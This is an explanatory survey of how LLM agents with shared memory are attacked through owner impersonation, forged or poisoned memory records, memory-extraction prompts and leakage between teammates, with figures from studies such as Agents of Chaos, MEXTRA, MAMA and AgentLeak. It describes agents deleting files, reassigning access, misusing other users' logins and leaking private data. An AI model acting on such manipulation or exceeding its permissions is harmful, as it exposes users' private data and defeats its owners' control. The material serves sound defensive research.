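| Evidence | Example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated account data | User number 58213 | The chat service, after a login |
| Display name | Helen Marsh | The user, who can change it |
| Claim in a message | "I'm on my private account today" | Anyone who can send a message |
| Stored note | "Marsh sometimes uses a private account" | Anyone who influenced an earlier write |

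Conventional software would look up the user number in a list of permissions and ignore the rest. A language model receives all four details as text in one prompt. Three of them suggest that the sender is Marsh, and the stored note explains why the number is unfamiliar. The model may accept that the sender is Marsh because the details are consistent, although only the number comes from a login.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents of Chaos* that an agent's standing instructions may name its owner, but the model cannot use them to verify who is writing. In one of the study's tests, however, an agent rejected more than 14 variations of a message with fake administrator tags.

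### Posing as the owner

For the red-teaming study *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks attacking six OpenClaw agents to find their weaknesses. The agents had memory files, e-mail and accounts on the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

One researcher repeatedly asked an agent, Ash, for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris". Ash noticed in the same channel that the user number had not changed, and refused again. But it accepted the name as proof of identity in a new private channel, where it could not see the earlier conversation. It then followed the researcher's instructions to delete its memory files, change its own name and reassign administrative access.

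Another researcher later used the same trick to report a made-up emergency, and Ash emailed a defamatory warning about a named man to its whole contact list.

Neither impersonation led to a reported leak of private data. The study's main disclosures went to a researcher who did not pose as the owner. After he made an urgent technical request, Ash sent him a list of 124 e-mails, most unrelated to him, and later the text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a Social Security number but revealed it, along with a bank account number, when asked for the full e-mails. The researcher had told Jarvis a false story about a project but had not claimed to be Jarvis's owner.

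In the invented company, the outsider would open a new chat under Marsh's name and ask for the supplier list. The reporting agent would accept the name, fetch the list using its own access to the shared store, and send it. Shapira and colleagues demonstrated the impersonation and the disclosure in separate cases. They did not estimate how often either would succeed. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

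An agent can correctly reject an impersonator for poor reasons. A researcher e-mailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen, so they would have trusted the impostor if the warning had been true. Each agent also treated the other's agreement as further support.

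A leak that follows an impersonation may also have a different cause. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants with memory, includes 73 requests that the assistant should refuse. The researchers added a claim to be the owner or to have the owner's permission. The models already disclosed 94% to 99% of the protected facts without such a claim, so adding one could hardly increase disclosure. An experiment on identity deception therefore needs a comparison in which the same person makes the same request honestly.

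### Posing as a teammate

The outsider could instead pose as the payments agent and send the reporting agent a routine-looking request for the supplier list, supposedly to check a payment. If the software does not authenticate agents and sends replies to whatever address the message gives, the outsider receives the list.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) describes attackers who tamper with an agent's credentials or hijack the identifier it uses in messages. In an example from the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), an attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a trusted database tool but with higher priority, so agents connect to the malicious tool and expose their data. Neither work measures the threat, and there appears to be no published experiment on how often agents disclose private memory to an attacker posing as a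 teammate.

An accident in *Agents of Chaos* shows how confusion about a teammate can lead an agent to disclose information. The agent Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself, although nobody had impersonated anyone and the messages were correctly labelled with Flux's own user number. It began to post its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy, and took about six minutes to resolve the confusion.

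### Forging who wrote a record

A forged record lets the outsider get the list without posing as Marsh when asking for it. Suppose the shared store contains a forged note, apparently from Marsh, saying that an auditor called Pell may receive supplier prices. A week later the outsider writes as Pell. The reporting agent retrieves the note, treats it as Marsh's decision and sends the list.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) shows how such a record can enter an agent's memory. In one run on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the user asked for a summary of four unread e-mails. One came from an attacker but looked like a routine note the user had sent himself. The agent saved the content of that e-mail to the persistent user profile but left it out of the summary, so nothing in the chat revealed the change.

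An attacker may not have to hide who is posting. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack in which the software correctly labels the attacker as the author of a post. The attacker presents a preference in a form, such as a quotation, that makes it harder to tell whose preference it is. The victim's agent then remembers it as its own user's preference, an error that checking the post's author would not catch.

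A document's authorship can also change after an agent has accepted it. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to co-write a "constitution" for its Discord server and keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added rules and a list of banned members. Ash followed the new text, removed people from the server and, without being asked, shared the link with other agents.

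So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, measured how much an agent relies on a written note of who owns a login. They used AppWorld, a simulation with 99 users who have accounts for shopping, e-mail and payments. In the main test, the agent's memory held another user's valid login in place of the requester's own. The researchers changed only the words around the login. The table shows how many of 35 runs used the other person's account.

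| What the memory contained | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No stored logins | 0 | 0 |
| Login record with no owner | 31 | 31 |
| Login record, true owner at the end | 23 | 28 |
| Login record, true owner at the start | 4 | 3 |
| Login record, requester falsely named at the start | 32 | 30 |
| Note about an earlier session, no owner | 9 | 20 |
| Note about an earlier session, true owner named | 0 | 1 |
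| Note about an earlier session, requester falsely named | 13 | 19 |

Naming an account's true owner prevented most misuse if the name came early enough, but a false name removed that protection. Even with the true owners named in memory, an unverified claim in the prompt could steer the agents to a particular account. In two sets of 10 runs with the claim, they acted in that account 9 and 8 times. Without it, they never did.

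This study had no attacker, but some of the harm was a loss of privacy. When agents given the record with no owner misused an e-mail account, they mostly read the other person's mail. So and colleagues deliberately chose a risky set-up with only one login to try. When the requester's own login was also in memory, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 with DeepSeek and to none with Sonnet. Ordinary retrieval from a shared store returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that tasks required, but the agents rarely used it.

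### When a claim becomes a standing permission

If an agent accepts a claim about someone's identity and stores it in memory, the stored note can act as a standing permission. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can "Poison" Their Memories* compares this to someone secretly writing in an employee's notebook, "Requests from this person have already been approved." The note has no effect until that person makes a request, and by then the employee may have no reason to ask who wrote it.

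Agents can also be deceived because of what they fail to remember. Ash's suspicion of the false Chris did not carry over to the new channel, where the impostor changed the agent's persistent files.

False permissions can form even without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) compared the permissions in agents' memories with a ledger of the real ones. In simulated purchasing tasks, memory contained a false permission in 25.9% of cases, and agents took unauthorised actions in 26.6%. Some false permissions came from incorrect updates, and others were permissions that should have expired. Repeating requests with only the memory corrected showed that the false records caused unauthorised actions.

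No published study appears to have measured the full chain from a stored false identity to a later leak. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Your Agent, Their Asset*. They tested a live OpenClaw agent connected to e-mail, payment software and files. In one case, they got the agent to store an attacker's web address in the owner's profile as a backup location. When asked in a later session to copy login details to "my backup location", the agent sent them to the attacker. It had refused this request before the profile was changed.

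The table gives the rates for all attacks on the files that describe the agent, its owner and its rules:

| Model | Harmful action without poisoning | False entry stored | Harmful action, once stored | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 93.1% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 85.4% | 91.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 96.2% | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 65.4% | 60.8% | 33.1% |

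The researchers measured the third rate separately, on agents whose files already contained the false entry, so multiplying the rates for the two stages does not give exactly the figure in the last column.

These results don't measure how often false identities cause leaks, because they combine leaks with actions such as deleting e-mails and issuing refunds, and the leak described above involved a false destination rather than a false person. The study used a single agent, and the researchers planted the entries through its normal chat channel, which a stranger might not be able to use. It does show that an agent can store a false record of whom or what to trust in one session and act on it in another.

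### False beliefs about who is human

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *Will LLM-powered Agents Bias Against Humans?*) studied a different false belief, that a human counterpart is really a machine. It measured biased allocation of points, not disclosure of data.

In the experiment, 64 simulated agents divided points between pairs of recipients by choosing one of 13 columns. Column 7 was roughly neutral, and lower columns favoured the agent's own group. When both groups consisted of agents, the agents favoured their own group. This bias disappeared when the software described the other group as human.

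The researchers then planted the false belief in two ways. They wrote it into the agent's profile once, or added a sentence to the notes that the agent saved after each round. In the version where favouring one's own group cost the other group least, the average choice changed as follows:

- No attack: 6.95
- False belief in the profile: 6.16
- False belief in memory: 2.82
- Both: 2.22

The effect of the profile faded over time, but that of the repeated notes in memory lasted. With both attacks and the payoffs under which the other group lost most, the average fell only from 6.73 to 6.02, so the size of the bias depended heavily on the rules of the game. The attacker also needed to alter the profile or the notes, which takes more access than sending a message. Wang, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the effect carries over to real deployments. In a small test, a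 filter that blocked unverified claims about identity removed the measurable bias.

### Is this just poor access control?

Most of the cases above are ordinary access-control failures, because the software lets a language model decide who may see what. A program that checked the user number before every privileged action would have stopped the false Chris in both channels. A program that let only the owner retrieve the owner's e-mails would have prevented the disclosures by Ash and Jarvis. Similarly, So and colleagues treat owner labels as a second layer behind access control, and found that only separating the store by user eliminated exposure to other people's logins.

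But access control can enforce a false permission if it relies on a false record. *MutMem* (2026), which describes a signed memory system, lists as a threat an honest signer whose content is false. In the invented company, the intake agent is allowed to write to the shared store, and the reporting agent is allowed to read it and send reports. If the intake agent stores the forged permission for Pell, the list reaches the outsider even though each agent stays within its technical rights.

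The company could avoid this by taking permissions only from a protected directory, never from memory. *Manufactured Confidence* includes a prompt that warns an access-control agent that its memory may be unreliable and requires it to check such a directory before deciding. Having software perform the check would be safer, since models don't follow written rules consistently. So and colleagues added an instruction to use only the requester's logins. In runs with the record that had no owner, this reduced misuse from 31 to 13 of 35 runs with DeepSeek, but only from 31 to 25 with Sonnet.

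## How private data leaks from one agent's memory to another

An attacker can obtain private data without impersonating anyone. An ordinary user can ask an agent to reveal its stored records, an insider agent can question its teammates, and honest agents can pass on unnecessary details. Suppose the outsider still wants the invented company's supplier prices, which the payments agent keeps in its private store. The attack succeeds if the prices appear in any text that the outsider or an agent they control can read.

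### Getting one agent to reveal its records

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes MEXTRA, which attacks the same kind of agent as the MINJA poisoning attack, one that reuses past cases as examples. The questions in those cases can be private. For example, a doctor's question about treatment may reveal a patient's illness. The attacker has only an ordinary user account and tries to collect as many past questions as possible.

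Each attack message has two parts. In the first, the attacker asks for the past questions that the agent has just retrieved, so that the agent doesn't return other material from its prompt, such as descriptions of its tools. In the second, the attacker tells the agent to return these questions in a form that its normal work allows. For example, a shopping agent that can only search and click can type the questions into the search box.

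Each message can reveal at most k questions, because the agent sees only the k records it retrieves. The attacker therefore sends many different messages to reach different records. The researchers sent 30 messages to each of two GPT-4o agents, each with 200 stored records.

| | Hospital records agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Records retrieved per message (k) | 4 | 3 |
| Different records retrieved | 55 | 27 |
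| Different questions revealed | 50 | 26 |
| Messages that revealed every retrieved question | 83% | 87% |

The hospital agent retrieved 120 records in total but revealed only 50 different questions, mainly because the messages kept retrieving the same records. Without the second part of the message, the totals fell to 36 and 6.

Retrieval by edit distance exposed more data than retrieval by meaning. The hospital agent revealed 50 questions when it used edit distance and 20 when it used cosine similarity with a common encoder. An attacker who knows the retrieval method can partly offset this reduction by adapting messages to it. Given 50 messages adapted to its cosine search, the shopping agent retrieved 84 different records instead of 35, though it did not reveal all of them.

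The hospital agent revealed more stored questions as its memory grew, from 31 with 50 records to 59 with 500. The paper concludes that a larger memory is riskier, but the share of records revealed fell from 62% to 12%, so each patient was less likely to be exposed.

The researchers tested only single agents and acknowledge that all users shared one memory. Separate memories for each user would stop someone with an ordinary account from reaching other users' records.

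Lin and colleagues describe two later attacks, both from 2026. ADAM uses the agent's answers to estimate what the memory contains and adapts its next questions to that estimate. ADAM's success rate is the share of attempts that reveal at least one record the attacker has not yet seen, so a 90% success rate over 100 attempts could yield only 90 records from a store of 10,000. MRM-MIA tests whether the memory contains a record the attacker already has in mind. It asks several questions that might prompt the agent to recall the record and combines the results. A competitor of Northgate Paper could use this to learn whether the company had received a particular offer.

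In *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), the attacker controls a tool that the agent uses. The tool plants a lasting command in the agent's short-term memory, and the tool's later replies steer the agent to different parts of its long-term memory. The agent then sends what it finds to the tool. Separate memories for each user would not prevent this if the agent called the tool while working for the victim.

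Such leaks also happen with recent models. *Is it my preference?*, a paper on how an agent can mistake a stranger's preference for its user's, also measured privacy leaks on six models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek V4. Its attack succeeded in 50.0% to 74.0% of cases, compared with 22.4% to 52.0% for the best of three other attacks.

### An inquisitive teammate

*Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker that is one of the agents on the team. Its test framework, MAMA, gives private data to a target agent and measures how much of it reaches the attacker.

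The experiment used 25 tasks based on synthetic documents, with 104 private items in total. One document is an adoption certificate that gives a child's name and date of birth. In each task, only the target agent receives the document. All the agents receive general background and a question, such as what the certificate's identification number is for, but this public text contains none of the private items.

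Each agent first writes an answer and a note of up to 100 words for its own memory. Then, in each of up to ten rounds, it reads its own last answer and note, along with its neighbours' last answers, and updates its answer and note. Agents never see one another's notes.

The researchers told the target to use its private knowledge when relevant but to be cautious about sensitive information. They told the attacker to be curious and helpful, and to collect all the information the task requires. They also tried telling the attacker openly to steal private data, but in pilot runs this often led to refusals, so the main results use the cooperative wording.

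Liu and colleagues compared six topologies:

- In a chain, the agents form a line and talk only to the agents next to them.
- A circle is a chain with its ends joined.
- In a star, every agent talks only to a central hub.
- In a star-ring, the outer agents of a star also talk to their neighbours.
- In a tree, each agent talks to the one above it and up to two below.
- In a complete graph, every agent talks to every other.

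They tested teams of four, five and six agents, placed the target and attacker in different positions, and ran each arrangement three times. Their main measure is

leakage rate = Σ|Ŝᵢ| / Σ|Sᵢ|

Here Sᵢ is the set of private items in task i, Ŝᵢ is the set of those items that the attacker recovers, and the bars mean the number of items in a set. An item counts as recovered if the attacker's final message contains it word for word, or if a language model judges that a reader could reliably infer it. If three tasks contain 4, 5 and 3 private items and the attacker recovers 2, 0 and 1 of them, the leakage rate is 3 / 12, or 25%, although two of the three tasks leaked something.

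### How distance reduces leakage

The table gives the leakage rates for a chain of six agents when the first agent holds the private data.

| Steps from target to attacker | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.80% | 13.78% | 5.45% | 7.69% |
| 2 | 13.46% | 8.01% | 0.64% | 5.13% |
| 3 | 6.41% | 5.77% | 0.00% | 0.96% |
| 4 | 3.53% | 7.69% | 0.00% | 2.24% |
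| 5 | 1.28% | 6.41% | 0.32% | 0.96% |

With 104 items and three runs, the attacker had 312 chances to recover an item. On Llama, it succeeded 68 times when it was next to the target and 4 times when it was at the other end of the chain.

An item that travels five steps passes through four other agents, and each has to repeat it. If each one repeats an item with probability p, the leakage rate at distance d is

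L(d) = L(1) × p^(d − 1)

The first and last Llama rates imply p = 0.49, so each additional agent roughly halved the leakage. For distances two to four, the formula gives 10.7%, 5.2% and 2.6%, a little below the measured rates. DeepSeek's leakage, however, hardly fell after the second step, so distance may not protect every team equally.

Distance also seems to explain most of the differences between topologies. The next table gives the average rates for teams of six across all tested positions.

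| Topology | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 25.32% | 18.70% | 4.49% | 4.27% |
| Star-ring | 23.64% | 14.98% | 2.64% | 3.20% |
| Star | 23.18% | 16.35% | 2.24% | 4.06% |
| Circle | 16.99% | 12.82% | 3.31% | 3.74% |
| Tree | 15.14% | 12.42% | 2.36% | 5.25% |
| Chain | 12.95% | 11.45% | 2.22% | 4.08% |

On Llama, a complete graph leaked about twice as much as a chain. In a complete graph, the attacker is always one step from the target, while in a chain of six agents it can be up to five steps away. When the attacker and target were neighbours in the chain, the average leakage was 25.0%, almost the same as in the complete graph. The chain therefore reduced leakage only between agents that were farther apart.

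Liu and colleagues recommend arranging agents in sparse or hierarchical teams, with the attacker and target far apart. A company can't know which agent will turn hostile, but it can guess which are most exposed. The invented company could keep the agent that reads strangers' e-mails several steps away from the one that stores the prices.

The results from the two GPT models support the advice less, because their leak rates are all low and close together. On GPT-4o-mini, the tree leaked most. One percentage point is about one item per run, so small differences may be due to chance.

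The experiment also had no shared store, through which the prices could reach a distant agent in one step.

### What leaked, and when

Most leakage happened in the first two or three rounds, and the rates levelled off by the third or fourth. Liu and colleagues suggest that later rounds mostly repeat what the agents have already said. Stopping a discussion after five rounds instead of ten would therefore do little to protect private data.

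Dates and times leaked most, followed by locations, contact details and identifiers issued by organisations. Names leaked much less, and regulated identifiers such as Social Security and credit-card numbers hardly ever did. This order was the same for every topology and team size. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the models' safety training, which makes them more careful with identities than with facts that look like background.

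The tasks may also account for some of the measured leakage, because a helpful answer can require information from the private document. In one example, the question is how customers can get updates about a power outage, and the private document contains a contact e-mail address for them. The test counts this address as private although it is the most useful answer. In another example, the question is what a newly admitted student should do next, and the private document contains the address where the student should enrol.

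GPT-4o's average leak rates were between 1.17% and 5.13% across all topologies and team sizes, compared with 6.84% to 29.65% for Llama. GPT-4o also leaked less than GPT-4o-mini in 17 of 18 combinations of topology and team size, although Liu and colleagues single out GPT-4o-mini as especially low. The same model played both the target and the attacker, so GPT-4o's rates could be low because it leaked less as a target or because it was less persistent as an attacker. An outsider who controls an agent might run it on a different model.

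The test also provides little evidence about lasting memory, because the target's private "memory" is text in its standing instructions and all the agents' notes disappear when the run ends. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and each team had a single attacker that could only exchange text with its neighbours. Because this attacker behaves like a curious colleague, an honest agent in the same position might also have learned some of the same information.

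### Leaks that the final answer does not show

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) compared teams of agents with and without an attacker, and examined each team's internal messages and memory as well as its final answer. In one example from its audit of healthcare systems, a scheduling agent sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent, then gave the user a harmless appointment confirmation.

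The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. A typical scenario contains 29 sensitive fields, such as a diagnosis or salary, but the task requires only three. Each of five models ran every scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker. A run counted as leaking if any unnecessary field appeared, even in paraphrase. Excluding failed runs left 4,979 pairs of runs.

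| Where the field appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The two-agent team revealed less in its final answers but more overall. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that the coordinator's more structured instructions may explain part of the improvement in final answers. In 41.7% of all runs, the final answer was clean but a message or the shared memory was not. The paper calls this the share of violations that an audit of final answers would miss, but that understates the problem because 41.7% is a share of all runs. Violations occurred in 68.9% of runs, and such an audit would miss about 61% of those (41.7 / 68.9).

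Every run that leaked private data in shared memory also leaked some in a message or the final answer, so including shared memory did not increase the number of runs with leaks. However, shared memory can keep a private field for later tasks.

For all five models, messages leaked more often than final answers. The rates were 28.1% and 3.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 76.8% and 17.2% for GPT-4o, and 96.2% and 47.5% for Mistral Large. GPT-4o's high rate for messages seems to contradict its low rates in MAMA, but the two studies count differently. MAMA counts the share of private items that leak, while AgentLeak counts runs with at least one leak. If each of 26 forbidden fields leaked independently with a probability of only 4%, the chance of at least one leak would be

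1 − 0.96²⁶ = 0.65

Attacks made almost no difference to how often messages leaked. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attacker, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one. The paper reports a 79.9% success rate for attacks, but it counts any leak as a success, and many of these leaks would probably have happened anyway. In a separate comparison of four agent frameworks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs, which the paper attributes to the absence of attacks. That cannot be the reason, because the 69.3% rate in the main results was also measured without attacks.

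In this benchmark, an agent leaks data when it shares more than the task requires, which is not always a breach of confidentiality. El Yagoubi and colleagues say that sharing between trusted agents may be acceptable if the company also secures its logs. However, a compromised agent, or someone who reads the logs, could later get data that should never have been shared. The benchmark is strict about what counts as unnecessary sharing. A language model identified 82% of the leaks, though a human expert agreed with 94 of 100 sampled detections.

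In a smaller test, a filter on final answers cut leakage in those answers from 48% to 1% but left internal leakage unchanged at 31%. The researchers also built a filter for messages and memory, which cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because the filter sometimes removed information that agents needed.

### How small leaks add up along a chain

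Agents can also together reveal a secret that none of them states. Suppose one agent in the invented company reports that Northgate delivered 400 boxes of paper, and the next adds that the company paid $12,000 for them. Neither mentions the price per box, but anyone who reads the final report can work out that it is $30.

*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) analyses how leaks accumulate when each agent passes its output to the next. Agent i has a secret Sᵢ and produces an output Oᵢ from that secret, the previous agent's output and some public information. An adversary sees only O_N, the output of the last of the N agents.

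They measure leakage by the mutual information between the output O and the secret S, written I(O; S), which is how much knowing O reduces uncertainty about S. It is zero if the output reveals nothing about the secret, and one bit if the secret is equally likely to be yes or no and the output reveals which.

Suppose each agent's output leaks at most εᵢ about its own secret, and the secrets are independent. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's theorem then limits the total leakage in the final output:

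I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σ 2^(N − i) εᵢ

For three agents, the limit on the total is 4ε₁ + 2ε₂ + ε₃. If every agent has the same individual limit ε, the total is at most 7ε for three agents and 31ε for five. Early agents have the largest weights, so the authors recommend the strictest protection at the start of the chain.

This is an upper limit and does not mean that leakage really doubles at each step. If the public information is fixed, a much lower limit applies. The last agent sees only its predecessor's output, so it cannot pass on more about earlier secrets than that output contains. It can add at most ε_N about its own. If L_N is the total leakage after N agents, then

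L_N ≤ L_(N − 1) + ε_N

The total leak is therefore at most the sum of the individual leaks, which is 5ε for five agents instead of 31ε. Small leaks can still add up, but in this case the total does not grow exponentially with the number of agents.

In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and medical exam questions, the average estimated leakage also rose steadily, from 0.49 with two agents to 0.70 with three, 0.90 with four and 1.05 with five. Attempts to obtain sensitive information failed 42% of the time with two agents and 21% of the time with five. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri consider these results consistent with their theorem, but leakage increases of 0.21, 0.20 and 0.15 look more like steady addition than doubling. The comparison is loose, however, because the experiments report an average and the theorem limits a total.

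Training the agents to reveal less about their secrets cut the average leakage for five agents from 1.05 to 0.14, but success on harmless tasks fell from 87% to 81%. The method requires access to the models' weights, and the largest model tested had 7 billion parameters.

Longer chains leaked more in this study, whereas greater distance reduced leakage in MAMA. The results are compatible because MAMA measures the leakage of one agent's secrets, which other agents may drop along the way. In Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's chains, each additional agent has its own secret, and the last agents' secrets are close to the final output.

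## How stored errors degrade a system over time

Agents rely on old records when they write new ones, so a single false record can affect more and more of a team's work. A system has degraded if it does worse than before on the same kind of task. Researchers measure this by the share of correct answers, the number of wrong actions, the resources needed to complete a task, or the useful records and functions the system has lost.

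These measures can give different results. Suppose the invented company's payments agent pays 100 invoices a month, two of them from Northgate Paper. If it sends both Northgate payments to the false account, its accuracy is still 98%, even though both payments were stolen. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security system that writes its own rules after observing real attacks. An attacker can use this process to make it store a harmful rule. The rule still blocks the original attacks, so a security test shows no decline, but the agent permanently loses some of its usefulness.

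*Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (Sakib and Das, 2026) compares an agent's answers with one clean memory and one poisoned memory, so it measures the immediate effect of poisoning but not whether the damage grows over time. The agent answers multiple-choice questions, and putting false information into its memory changed its answers in 82 of 1,064 cases, or 7.7%. Judging by the percentages for the individual tests, Phi3-14B, the weakest of the four models, accounted for 57 of the 82 changes. The count includes any change of answer, even from wrong to right.

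### Bad records produce more bad records

When an agent retrieves a record of a very similar task, it tends to produce a result similar to the recorded one. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) calls this "experience-following". If the recorded result was wrong, the agent may repeat the mistake and save it as a new record, so the error propagates without an attacker. In tests of three agents on three different tasks, selectively adding and deleting records improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over simpler policies.

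How fast errors multiply depends on how often agents read bad records and how often they pass the errors on. The following illustrative model does not come from a published study. A store contains n records, a share p of them is bad, and nobody deletes any. For each task, an agent retrieves k records at random and writes one new record. The new record can be bad only if at least one of the retrieved records is bad, in which case it is bad with probability w.

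The chance that the agent retrieves at least one bad record is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the chance that it writes a bad one is

w × [1 − (1 − p)^k]

When p is small, the probability that a new record is bad is approximately k × w × p. The share of bad records, p, grows only if new records are bad more often than existing ones, so k × w must exceed 1.

With k = 3 and w = 0.5, the product is 1.5, so a small bad share grows. Growth slows as bad records become common, because an agent that retrieves two or three of them still writes only one record. The share settles where

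p = 0.5 × [1 − (1 − p)³]

which gives p = (3 − √5) / 2, or about 38%.

The share of bad records takes a long time to reach that level. If 10 of 1,000 records are bad at the start, each new record hardly changes the share. While the share p is small, it grows in proportion to n^(kw − 1), which here is the square root of n. By this approximation, the share doubles when the store has grown to four times its size, which takes 3,000 tasks. The full formula gives about 3,260 tasks, by which time the number of bad records has risen from 10 to about 85.

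The number of bad records can rise even while their share falls. With w = 0.2, k × w is 0.6, and after 9,000 tasks about 40 of the 10,000 records are bad. Unlike in the model of infection between agents, bad records never disappear here, and good records only dilute them.

Random retrieval is the least realistic assumption. Real systems retrieve records on similar subjects, so errors can spread much faster within one subject than in the store as a whole. Suppose the store has 20 records about Northgate's account, one of them false, and agents retrieve only from those 20 and any later records about the account. By the same formula, the false share doubles from 5% to 10% after roughly 100 Northgate tasks. This is an average, and results can vary widely by chance when there is only one false record. The model also keeps w constant, although a genuine record in the same prompt may help the agent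 avoid the error. Deletion could slow or speed up the growth, depending on which records the system deletes.

### Summaries make claims too confident

A record can also become more harmful without multiplying. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents turn a user's doubtful claim into lasting guidance. They ran the 1,600 tasks in their benchmark, PASB, with 16 models on both Hermes and OpenClaw. In a first chat of five turns, the user makes a claim, for example that it is never right to throw away belongings. The software then erases the conversation and starts a new chat with three neutral questions, so the claim can reach the second chat only through notes the agent has written.

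In 38.8% of runs, the notes gave the claim more authority than the user had, for example by presenting it as a fact or a standing preference. In 25.0%, they left out who had made the claim. It is unclear exactly what the 38.8% covers. With the model MiniMax-M3 on Hermes, agents saved the claim in 22.8% of runs, but the rate for added authority was 34.1%, so the two rates must use different counts.

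The main measure, downstream failure, averages how often the later answers agreed with the claim, used it in their reasoning, treated it as fact or extended it. The last two rows of the table compare the newest models from four families with their predecessors.

| Models | Failure if the agent saved the claim | Failure if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 68.1% | 35.6% |
| Newest generation | 40.8% | 16.8% |
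| Predecessors | 75.9% | 47.3% |

Newer models failed less often, but their failure rate still more than doubled when the claim was saved. Failure on other subjects also rose, from 17.8% to 43.4%. Some of the gap may exist because agents saved claims they already found convincing, but it was still 28.4 percentage points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task. PASB shows that a claim can gain authority after one round of writing and reading, but it doesn't test whether the claim gains more with each rewrite.

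Summaries can also make a temporary fact look permanent. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) examined memory software that changes the tense of a note, for example from "is using" to "uses". Three models read old notes in both forms and estimated how likely the facts were to still hold. The estimates were 16 to 32 points lower for "is using". If Northgate "is using" another account during a merger and the intake agent stores that it "uses" the account, the payments agent may rely on that account for too long. A date in the note can reduce this problem. *Manufactured Confidence* likewise reports that an outdated remark can become a settled fact in memory, which misled all five models in its tests.

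### Harmful procedures outlive their source

An agent may use a procedure in many different tasks, including the task of writing new procedures. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, studied this with Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a computer. After each round, a model condensed the agent's work into short written procedures, or skills. The software put all of them in the agent's prompt from then on. If M_r is the collection after round r and S_r is the set of new skills, then

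M_r = M_(r−1) ∪ S_r

The model writes S_r with M_(r−1) in its context. A flawed skill can therefore influence later skills even if none of them mentions it.

The agent's success rate rose until the third round and then fell. After the fifth round, it was only 2 percentage points higher than after the first. There was no attacker, and every skill came from a task the agent had completed. Some skills were harmful on their own, while others were harmful only when the agent used them together, because their instructions conflicted.

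Shang and colleagues then removed the harmful source skills, which recovered only 17% of the lost performance. According to Lin and colleagues, also removing all of those skills' descendants recovered more, but not everything. Shang and colleagues count a skill as a descendant if the model had the harmful skill in its context when it wrote the new one. Without a filter, this includes every skill from all later rounds, so removing them all would also delete the good skills from those rounds. The paper calls the contamination "structurally irreversible", but a company that had kept an earlier copy of the collection could roll back to it, as a later section explains.

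Inheritance may not be the only cause of the decline, because a long prompt full of skills can also distract an agent. If distraction were the cause, removing a few harmful skills would recover little even if the others had inherited nothing. Removing the descendants also shortens the prompt, so the larger recovery could have either cause. A fairer test would replace the descendants with the same number of harmless skills. The samples were also small, with 50 tasks for learning and 25 for the final test, so a single task changed the score by 2 or 4 percentage points.

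In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a similar cycle, which they call "error reproduction". An agent derives a rule from its experience, acts on the rule, and derives another rule from the result. In their alternative design, the agent stores only what happened and works out new guidance for each task. Of the designs they tested, this one had the highest overall success rate on new tasks and used the fewest model calls on average. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* reports a similar result. Agents that could choose whether to keep, delete or merge their records kept the original episodes by default, and did better than agents that had to merge them.

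These results support keeping original episodes, but a design that prevents a model from corrupting its own notes may also preserve an attacker's text more faithfully.

### Bad records crowd out good ones

A system can stop retrieving a good record without deleting it, because retrieval returns only a fixed number of records. In the invented company, it returns two, which in July are the false account number and the true one. If the payments agent's record of the July payment to the false account outscores the true number in August, both retrieved records will name 9032. The agent will then no longer see the true number, even though it is still stored.

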